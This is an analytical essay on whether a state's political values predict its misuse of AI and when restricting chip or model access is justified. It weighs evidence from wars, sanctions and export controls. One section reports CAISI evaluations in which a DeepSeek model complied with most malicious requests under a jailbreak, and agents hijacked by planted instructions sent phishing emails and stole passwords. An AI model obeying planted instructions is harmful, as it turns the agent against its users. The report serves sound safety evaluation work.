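Alexander Downes studied the deliberate targeting of civilians in wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that democracies were no more restrained than autocracies. In long wars of attrition, democracies were if anything slightly more likely to attack civilians. Governments mostly targeted civilians when they grew desperate to win or to limit their own losses, or when they wanted to annex land inhabited by people they didn't want there. Elected leaders may feel more pressure to win or limit losses because the families of dead soldiers vote. One of his examples is Britain's naval blockade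 of Germany in the First World War, which caused mass hunger.

Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco analysed the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and also found no sign that regime type explained the killing of civilians. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions did not kill fewer civilians either, which counts against judging states by their promises instead of their values.

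The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. The bombs it dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, most of them civilians. The case shows that a democracy can use a decisive weapon on a city when it alone has one. It doesn't show that an autocracy would have been more restrained, and it is hard to believe that Hitler would have been.

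The Soviet germ-weapons programme is evidence for the other side. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on anthrax, plague and smallpox until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had also developed germ weapons, for more than 25 years, but it renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed. An autocracy can probably hide a programme of that size more easily because it has no free press or opposition to expose it. But this compares only two countries, and democracies have kept large secrets too, including the Manhattan Project.

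Military reach is the most obvious confounder when testing whether national values predict misuse of power. The Cold War roughly controls for it, because both superpowers could intervene almost anywhere. Soviet troops invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, while American troops fought in Vietnam and invaded Grenada and Panama. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the two countries to swing other countries' elections between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. Some of that difference reflects opportunity, as the Soviet Union's own allies seldom held elections worth influencing. Even so, this record gives little reason to expect the more democratic power to leave foreigners alone.

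In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Reports like this give a lopsided picture of who uses AI in cross-border attacks, because an American company looks for foreign spies among its customers and publishes what it finds, while American agencies are approved customers whose operations are secret.

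The United States used AI to help choose targets in its 2026 military campaign against Iran. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Amodei, when asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. If the strike was a mistake, it was an accident and not misuse. But Amodei's answer shows that even the supplier may be able to find out little about how a democracy uses AI in war.

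### How AI developers behave

Some misuse comes from people no government controls, such as criminals who want help with hacking or terrorists who want help with a pathogen. Preventing this misuse depends on whether the developer has built a model that refuses. This is the easiest part of the argument about values to test.

The most quoted result, which Anthropic cites, is that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests and American models with 8 percent. It comes from a September 2025 test in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the 94 percent was for DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, under a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards). Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the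 American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The US commerce secretary announced these findings as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the outcome. But the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large for presentation to explain. R1-0528 is now an old model, which is a better reason for caution.

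CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published the following July, is much less one-sided. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused most of the testers' 30 malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused when the testers asked it to build working attacks on software and didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the test.

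China's political system hardly changed between the two tests. Its Freedom House score was 9 in both of the last two editions. So if comparing two models from two companies is enough to show an improvement, that improvement has to come from something else, such as the developer's skill, its customers or the rules it works under.

CAISI's testing method also affects the comparison. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own machines, but it reached the closed American models through their developers' services, which add their own filters. CAISI notes that it might have got different results from Z.ai's own service. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from the difference between open-weight and closed models. That difference is still a real danger, because anyone who downloads an open model runs it without those filters.

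Publishing safety results is another test of a laboratory's conduct. By Anthropic's count for 2025, three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published safety results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and was summarizing other people's research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but described compliance elsewhere as patchy. It also credited the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab with publishing both a detailed framework for managing risks from frontier models and the results of its own tests.

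The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has compared developers from several countries by the same criteria. For its July 2026 index, seven experts, one of them from Beijing, graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators.

| Company | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
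| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, so nationality is somewhat informative. But the gap between the best and worst American companies is about twice the gap between those averages. Mistral, the leading French AI company, came last, although France ranks ninth in the world on V-Dem's democracy index. A customer who chose a supplier by its home country's democracy score would have preferred Mistral to every other company in the table.

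The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and four of the nine companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers thought Chinese regulation contributed more to the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba than the companies' own efforts did. If they are right, an authoritarian government raised its developers' grades by regulating them.

According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on malicious use and the dangers of the most advanced models. A Chinese laboratory may therefore work hard on what its government calls safety and still do badly on an American test. These differences in testing are probably the clearest way a country's political values influence its developers' practice.

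American policy may also be responsible for some of the gap. Several people the Asia Society interviewed in China for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argued that the limits on chips leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have a motive to argue this because they want the limits lifted, but the claim is plausible, since a company that is short of chips will be tempted to use them for training instead.

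Weak safeguards are common outside China too. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports results from a project that covered models from 15 developers around the world in late 2025. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35 percent refused less than a fifth of the time.

### Whether a frightened party would stop a runaway AI sooner

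Loss of control is a different danger from misuse, and some people think the usual ranking of governments should be reversed for it. An argument that circulated in June 2026 starts from the Chinese Communist Party's least attractive trait, its determination to stay in power. Such a party will see an AI that escapes human control as a rival. It already has officials inside companies and government agencies, and it can shut down a data centre without a court's permission or a vote in parliament. The American government, by contrast, has been reluctant to interfere with its AI companies and might act only after a public scandal.

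The argument's supporters point out that the Chinese government has sometimes put other goals ahead of developing AI quickly. It discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after the US government allowed the sale, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Both actions suggest that it is willing to hold the industry back, though neither had anything to do with runaway AI.

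The motive is believable, but a party can stop only what it knows about, and officials in authoritarian systems have strong reasons to hide bad news from their superiors. Soviet officials did so at Chernobyl, and local officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about a new virus at the end of 2019. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who noticed a model behaving strangely could safely report it only to superiors, who might not want to hear it. American engineers can resign and talk to a newspaper, and several have. When a reader of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asked whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had ever resigned over safety, nobody in the discussion gave an example.

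There is also little sign yet that the Party is watching for this danger. The Asia Society found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or on systems that escape human control. So the argument gives a fair reason to think Beijing would act forcefully once alarmed, but little reason to think it would be alarmed in time. In the freer country, warnings reach the public quickly but may not lead to action.

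### How strongly regime type predicts misuse

Regime type predicts domestic repression fairly well when full democracies are compared with all other regimes. This pattern holds across many countries and several decades, even after adjusting for wealth and war. The difference is large for mass killing. Among autocracies, small differences in score are almost useless for predicting repression. Because the definitions of regime type and repression overlap, the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the raw figures.

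To predict aggression and the killing of foreign civilians, a forecaster would do better to look at how far a state's forces can reach, what it wants from its neighbours and how badly its wars are going. Secret weapons programmes may be more common under autocracies, but there are too few known cases to estimate how much more common, and the best-hidden programmes are not counted. For attacks by criminals and terrorists, a model's safeguards matter far more than the constitution of the country it comes from.

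Wealth can bias comparisons of democracies and autocracies in both directions. Rich countries tend to be more democratic and less violent towards their own people, which makes democracy look more protective than it is. They also buy more surveillance equipment and weapons, which makes democracies look worse in any count of who owns them. Researchers can adjust for income across 147 countries, but not when comparing only the United States and China, because two countries are too few to separate the effect of income from that of democracy.

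All of this evidence also comes from governments that needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. If AI removes that need, the gap between democracies and autocracies in how they treat their own citizens could grow, or a democracy with already weakened courts and legislature could fall below the threshold that Davenport and Armstrong found. We can't tell from the past record which is more likely.

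## When a higher risk of misuse justifies restricting access

A government can be more likely than others to misuse AI and still be unlikely to do so. Suppose one state has a 4 percent chance of using a new model for some atrocity and another has a 2 percent chance. The first is twice as dangerous, but if a seller refuses every state like it, 24 out of 25 refusals will prevent no atrocity. Each refusal will also keep the model from doctors and engineers who wanted it, and the government may get an equivalent elsewhere.

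Writers on economic sanctions face the same problem, and many borrow their tests from just war theory. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Armstrong asks whether a measure is reasonably likely to achieve its aim and whether it would do more harm than it prevents. He also compares it with the government's other options, since a measure can be better than doing nothing and still be a poor choice.

For AI, this means that a restriction has to work, that no milder measure would be enough, and that the harm it does to innocent people is in proportion to the harm it prevents. Somebody should also be able to review and end the restriction, because the facts that justify it change. A model that finds unknown software flaws becomes less dangerous once people fix them, and a repressive government may fall or reform. Without review, a restriction can last a very long time. The United States has kept sanctions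 on Iranian oil for decades, although, as Armstrong points out, they have neither stopped Iran from sponsoring terrorism nor pushed it towards political reform.

### A simple test

Most of these conditions fit into one inequality. Restrict access if

(1 − *q*) × (*p* × *H* − *B*) > *R*

- *p* is the chance that access would lead the state to commit a severe misuse.
- *H* is the harm that the misuse would do.
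- *B* is the good that the access would do, for example in medicine, science and wages.
- *q* is the chance of substitution, so that the state gets an equivalent anyway.
- *R* is the cost of the restriction itself, such as enforcement, lost sales, retaliation and any dangerous race it sets off.

Multiplying *p* by *H* gives the expected harm. A refusal prevents that harm but also loses the good, so the formula subtracts *B*. If the state finds a substitute, the refusal changes neither the harm nor the good, so the bracket counts only to the extent that substitution fails. *R* is outside the bracket because somebody bears it whether or not the state finds a substitute.

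This example uses *H* = 1,000, *B* = 30 and *R* = 15, in any unit that can measure all three. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values of *p* and *q* in the table.

| *p* | *q* | Left side | Compared with *R* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 35 | Restrict |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.1 × (100 − 30) = 7 | Do not restrict |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5 | Do not restrict |
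| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (20 − 30) = −5 | Do not restrict |

The first two rows could describe the same government with the same intentions, differing only in how easily it can get the technology elsewhere. The seller should supply both the state at 0.02 and the one at 0.04, even though the second is twice as dangerous. A restriction is justified only if *p* is above 0.06 when *q* is 0.5, or above 0.18 when *q* is 0.9.

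Instead of refusing access or giving it in full, the seller could offer the model through a monitored service. Suppose that, for the state with a 0.10 chance of severe misuse, monitoring cut that chance to 0.03 and kept 25 of the 30 units of good. Refusing the service as well would then gain only 0.5 × (30 − 25) = 2.5, far less than it would lose. The seller should therefore keep the weights and offer the service.

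Substitution usually takes time, and a single *q* doesn't capture that delay. Suppose a hacking model is dangerous for 24 months, until defenders have caught up, and the harm and the good are spread evenly over that time. If a refusal delays the state by eight months, it works for a third of the dangerous period, so the left side for the state at 0.10 is about 23 and the refusal is worth it. With a four-month delay, the left side is only about 12 and the refusal is not worth it. The break-even delay is a little over five months.

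Expected harm is a poor measure of irreversible outcomes. If a government used powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove, nobody could correct the mistake of having given it access, and many people would accept a fairly large certain loss to avoid a small chance of that. A supporter of restrictions can raise *H* to reflect this. But a large enough *H* justifies refusing almost anything to almost anyone, and someone who fears that a race will end in uncontrollable AI can make *R* just as large.

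The test also leaves out rights. A dealer who sells electric-shock batons to a secret police force does wrong even if another dealer would have made the sale, but the formula permits the sale when *q* is close to 1. Armstrong calls such reasons for refusing to sell non-instrumental, because they don't depend on the refusal improving anyone's life.

### Trading with dictators

The philosopher Leif Wenar bases a trade policy on such a reason. In *Leif Wenar on Natural Resources and Clean Trade Policies* (2011), an interview with John Tessitore, he explains it through the example of Equatorial Guinea. A country's oil belongs to its people, as the first article of the main human rights covenants implies, but the dictator, Obiang, sells it without answering to them. American law still treats a company that buys from him as the rightful owner. If somebody more violent overthrew him, American law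 would recognise that person's sales instead. Wenar concludes that importing countries are receiving stolen goods and can stop by changing their own laws.

In Cato Unbound's *Living Up to Our Principles* (2008), Wenar would start with only the regimes that Freedom House rates 7, the worst score on its seven-point scale, because people in those countries could not possibly be authorising the sales. When a critic asked why countries rated 6 should be exempt, Wenar answered that governments may act on the certain cases while they argue about the harder ones. He also expected rulers rated 6 to improve their conduct to avoid a 7.

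Wenar's book *Blood Oil* (2015) develops the plan. The plan's obvious weakness is that a Western refusal to buy the oil matters little if China buys it instead, as *Ending the Curse of Oil*, in War on the Rocks, points out. Wenar responds by proposing a tariff. For every dollar's worth of oil that China bought from Obiang, the United States would collect a dollar in tariffs on Chinese imports and hold the money in trust for the people of Equatorial Guinea until they had a minimally accountable government. The tariff is meant to lower *q* in the formula, but it would also raise *R* because China would probably retaliate.

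Wenar's point about complicity applies to AI, since a company that supplies a ruler with tools of repression shares some responsibility for what he does with them. His argument about property gives no reason to withhold Nvidia's chips, because they are not stolen from the people of the country that buys them.

Critics reply that sanctions punish people already suffering under the ruler. Gochberg (2017), reviewing *Blood Oil*, thought Wenar said too little about costs in the exporting countries, which would probably fall mostly on the poor and powerless. Armstrong gives evidence for this. Dictators who lose income tend to protect their armies and allies and cut spending on everyone else. Oil sanctions on Iran led to shortages of treatment for cancer and haemophilia, and those on Iraq in the 1990s were followed by tens of thousands of civilian deaths, though he adds that later research has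 undermined the claim of half a million extra child deaths there. In one analysis he cites, extensive sanctions made disappearances of dissidents 115 percent more likely and torture 61 percent more likely.

Wenar argues that his plan is not a sanction, because it changes incentives instead of punishing anyone. Armstrong replies that most sanctions are also meant to change incentives, so their record is relevant to Wenar's plan.

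Larger studies have since reached similar conclusions. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) compared death rates across countries using methods designed to separate cause from correlation. They estimated that sanctions are associated with 564,000 excess deaths a year, about as many as armed conflicts cause, according to CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts*. CEPR, the think tank that Weisbrot helps to run, has long criticised American sanctions. But *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a literature review, also reports that United Nations sanctions shorten lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. Researchers disagree about which sanctions do the most damage. Rodríguez blames sanctions that the United States imposes alone, while a study described in *The impact of economic sanctions on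 health and health systems* found that United Nations sanctions cut life expectancy more.

These figures don't apply directly to AI, because they mostly come from measures that hit a whole economy, and a country without the newest chips can still import food and antibiotics. Armstrong excludes weapons from his argument, and he cites a study in which arms embargoes seemed to reduce violence inside the target country, while sanctions in general were associated with more violence. The philosopher Cécile Fabre, whom he discusses, finds it much easier to justify withholding goods with a single purpose, such as weapons, than goods that also serve ordinary life. By this reasoning, it is easier to justify withholding a model trained to pick targets for drones, which is close to a weapon, than a general-purpose chip, which a hospital or a prison could use.

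Sanctions also have a poor record of changing what governments do. Even on the most optimistic count that Armstrong reports, they fail at least twice as often as they succeed. This weakens the case for offering access to AI in exchange for political reform. It matters less to a government that only wants to keep a capability away from a rival, because withholding chips can do that even if the rival's leaders don't change their minds.

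The benefits of access may grow quickly, and those who expect the most from AI have the most reason to worry about withholding it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about AI, delaying access by a few years could greatly harm China's 1.4 billion people, most of whom had no say in the conduct that provoked the restriction. The restricting country can reduce that harm by exporting the medicines without exporting the chips used to discover them.

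It also matters whom the restriction protects. If the feared misuse is repression at home, the people who lose the benefits of AI are largely the people who escape the harm, and some of them might accept that trade. If it is an attack on Taiwan, a cancer patient in Chengdu loses those benefits to protect someone in Taipei. That may be justified, as it would be in a war of self-defence, but the restricting countries then owe the patient a greater effort to limit the loss.

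### Restrictions and the race

The largest part of *R* may be a more dangerous race between the countries building AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark attacks the "entente" strategy because it requires democracies to scale up AI quickly. He expects China to race in response, and both sides to cut corners on safety to finish first. He thinks people are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides lose control of the result if either finishes.

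He would prefer each country to set safety standards for its own benefit, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but they could not deploy human-level AI until they could quantify its risk, as makers of jet engines have to.

Tegmark's conclusion depends on loss of control being likely. One reader replied that the main question is whether loss of control is a bigger danger than near-permanent authoritarian rule, and suspected that Amodei considers authoritarian rule far more probable. Someone who expects developers to keep control of their systems should use a smaller value for *R*. The argument is also stronger against building quickly than against withholding chips, because a country could withhold chips without building quickly. Amodei now proposes roughly that, as he wants both chip controls and a slower pace.

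Withholding chips can still make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei's plan ends with global coordination, including with China, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

Another objection is that much of the race is a story told by American companies. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues make this case in a forthcoming paper, which one of them summarises in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.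 In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues find a different emphasis in China's plans. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint, concentrates on putting AI to use across industry and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. In the latest five-year plan, the government says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Public documents are weak evidence, since a government might not announce a race it hoped to win. But the researchers also point out that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project would require and which would be much harder to hide.

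If they are right, the United States risks starting the race it fears. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 said that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The idea of a race is also a poor guide to policy, because people use it to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible.

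Supporters of restrictions reply that a race is more dangerous when it is close. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level or just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could let them take more care and would give them bargaining power. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems researchers now need to study.

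This is a good argument if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has refused to do so because "whoever wins AI wins". A lead over China also doesn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. As for bargaining power, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One rivalry can't settle the question, but this one gives little reason to expect that a bigger lead will persuade the other side to negotiate.

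At some point, the lead would also have to be big enough to allow a slowdown. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. She asked how far would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chhabra had asked the Senate for as large a lead as possible. Anthropic names a figure, but in its hopeful scenario for 2028, the lead has reached that figure and is still growing.

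Qian thinks the reason is psychological. When tests show Chinese models behind, people worry about China's engineers, electricity or data instead. She finds these worries mostly misplaced. For example, Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material. If no evidence could show that the lead is sufficient, people can always use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down. A restriction justified this way fails the condition of review, because its supporters haven't said what would end it.

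### Whether chip controls have slowed China

According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of AI chips since 2022, and it tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years. The two sides interpret the average seven-month lag of Chinese models differently.

Supporters of the chip restrictions argue that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved if it could have bought whatever chips it wanted. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and now speaks for Anthropic, so he is defending his own record. But people with the opposite interest partly agree with him. Anthropic's paper quotes an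 executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge", and reports that leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint. Qian adds that the shortage makes it harder for them to recruit, because researchers want enough computing power to experiment.

According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tighter.

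The controls caused only part of the gap in computing power, because Chinese laboratories also have much less money. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion when Transformer's article appeared, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than American companies.

Critics say that China has found ways around the controls, and much of their evidence comes from Anthropic. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic treats these workarounds, along with distillation, as a reason to close the loopholes, but they are equally examples of substitution. The more China's progress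 has depended on them, the higher *q* has been under the current controls, so the case for tighter controls depends on showing that enforcement can lower *q*.

Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. If they are right, the controls lower *q* for a few years and raise it afterwards. Anthropic, which like Nvidia has money at stake, replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry before the controls began, and that the industry still can't make enough advanced chips or memory. The evidence so far favours Anthropic on this point, though a few years is a short time to judge an industry that takes decades to build.

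The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run far more than how good its best models are, so they protect better against misuse that requires a lot of computing. A government that wants to break into a power grid needs one capable model and a modest number of chips, and China will usually have such a model within a year. Reading and judging every message that a billion people send, or directing huge swarms of drones, would require enormous computing capacity, which is much harder to smuggle or copy. Even this protection weakens over time as engineers find ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

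Nobody knows how many of the seven months are due to the controls. In the example of the hacking model, a restriction had to cause a delay of a little over five months to be justified. A supporter who thinks the controls caused six of the seven months and a critic who thinks they caused two could disagree about whether to keep them, even if they agreed about the Chinese government's values and every other number in the formula.

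## Choosing what the restriction is based on: country, owner, user or use

A government that restricts a chip or an AI model must also decide whom the restriction applies to. It can base this on the buyer's country, considering whether that country is an ally or what kind of government it has. It can also consider who owns the buyer, what the buyer has done before, or how the buyer plans to use the product.

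| Test | What it predicts best | How the seller checks it | How a blocked buyer could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Attacks on the seller and its friends | Treaties and public positions | Its government changes sides |
| Regime type | Repression at home | Democracy indices | Its country democratises |
| Ownership | Who can give the buyer orders | Company registers and share records | Its owner sells control |
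| Buyer's record | A repeat of past abuses | Investigations, leaks, procurement records | It stops, shows that it has stopped, and applies for removal |
| Intended use | The particular misuse the seller fears | Contracts, inspections, logs | It accepts limits and monitoring |

The tests that officials can check quickly are the ones buyers have the least power to meet. A hospital director, for example, can't change her country's alliances or constitution. She can agree to have her hospital's use of the AI monitored, but that requires people to do the monitoring.

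### Allies and democracies

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom (1949–94) on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. The restrictions depended on which side a country was on. Portugal belonged to CoCom while it was a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member after army officers seized power in 1967. CoCom didn't embargo Yugoslavia, a one-party communist state that had broken with Stalin. In the 1980s the members relaxed their rules for China, another one-party state, which had become useful against Moscow.

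If the seller mainly fears an attack on itself or its friends, this is a sensible test. It does nothing for the people an allied government locks up, and it can shut out neutral democracies that threaten nobody. Alliances can also end before the equipment wears out. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran, and the revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 kept them. (Companies in allied countries may cheat, too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.)

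Regime type predicts repression at home better than it predicts attacks on foreigners, so it is more useful for preventing repression, which is where alliance is least useful. But a rule based on regime type would block every cancer researcher in an autocracy and still give access to the Italian intelligence services that used spyware on people who rescue migrants. Leif Wenar would use Freedom House's scores to decide whose oil to buy. Governments seldom write such scores into their export rules, perhaps because some of their best customers would score too low.

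### Owners, records and uses

An ownership test is based on the idea that whoever controls a company can give it orders. It covers the foreign branch of a company from a barred country, which a location test misses. It also covers a branch whose staff emigrated to get away from that country's government. It can miss a company in which a hostile government holds 49 percent of the shares and a friend of that government holds another 2 percent.

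In October 2019 the United States restricted sales to some Chinese buyers because of their past conduct. It put 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence for American goods. The companies included Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, which specialises in facial recognition. The Commerce Department said it listed all 28 for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Chinese companies without that record could go on buying, so the restriction was officially based on conduct rather than nationality, although it was imposed during a trade war with China.

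A company can get off the list. American officials listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used the company's products for censorship and surveillance. They removed it that October, after it promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. This test is weakest for new companies, because they have no record and anyone can register one.

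The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, restricts arms sales based on how the buyer would use the weapons. Article 6 bans a sale if the exporting state knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If the state doesn't know that, Article 7 requires it to assess the risk that the weapons would contribute to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and to consider safeguards to lower that risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, the state must refuse the sale. China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

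In 2021 the European Union added a similar test for surveillance technology to its export rules. Even if a product isn't on the EU's control list, an exporter needs a licence once the authorities have warned that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks find such a use must report it.

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, agree on a list of weapons and sensitive goods, but each member decides for itself whom to sell them to. No member can veto another's sale. Russia is a member and China isn't.

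A use test most directly targets the harm the seller wants to prevent, so it should block the fewest innocent buyers. But the seller has to find out what the buyer will do. A licensing officer can make a fair guess about how a police force will use rubber bullets. This is harder with AI chips, because a buyer can switch them from reading X-rays to censoring messages without a distant exporter knowing.

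### What decided the AI cases

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies had essentially unrestricted access to American chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Every other country got a quota, which for most was about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027.

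The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, also let large American and allied cloud companies build abroad outside the quotas. They had to keep 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

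BIS listed mass surveillance among the dangers it wanted to prevent, and all 18 favoured countries were democracies. But Switzerland, Poland and Portugal were placed in the same tier as Saudi Arabia, so being a democracy wasn't enough, and neither was NATO membership, which Poland and Portugal had. The 18 had explicitly sided with Washington in their policies towards China, according to The Diplomat (2025), so the deciding factor was alliance in a rather narrow sense. A second-tier country could improve its terms but could never reach the first tier, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

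The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would burden American businesses and insult dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Later that week, in Abu Dhabi, Trump announced plans for a very large AI campus there. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 top chips each for Humain and G42, an Emirati company.

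By then the Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Investment and weaker ties to China decided the Gulf deals. There is a reasonable case for the deals, because Huawei would have wanted the business. That case can't rest on democracy, since the Emirates score 0.08 on V-Dem's democracy index.

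Money played an even more visible role in chip sales to China. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from freely selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

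BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that the sale won't make any American customer wait longer for chips, and that China gets no more than half as many as the American market does. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Firms on existing blacklists remain barred, but the new conditions are mostly about supply, and none concerns repression. Oddly, a company in Beijing now gets a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of refusal.

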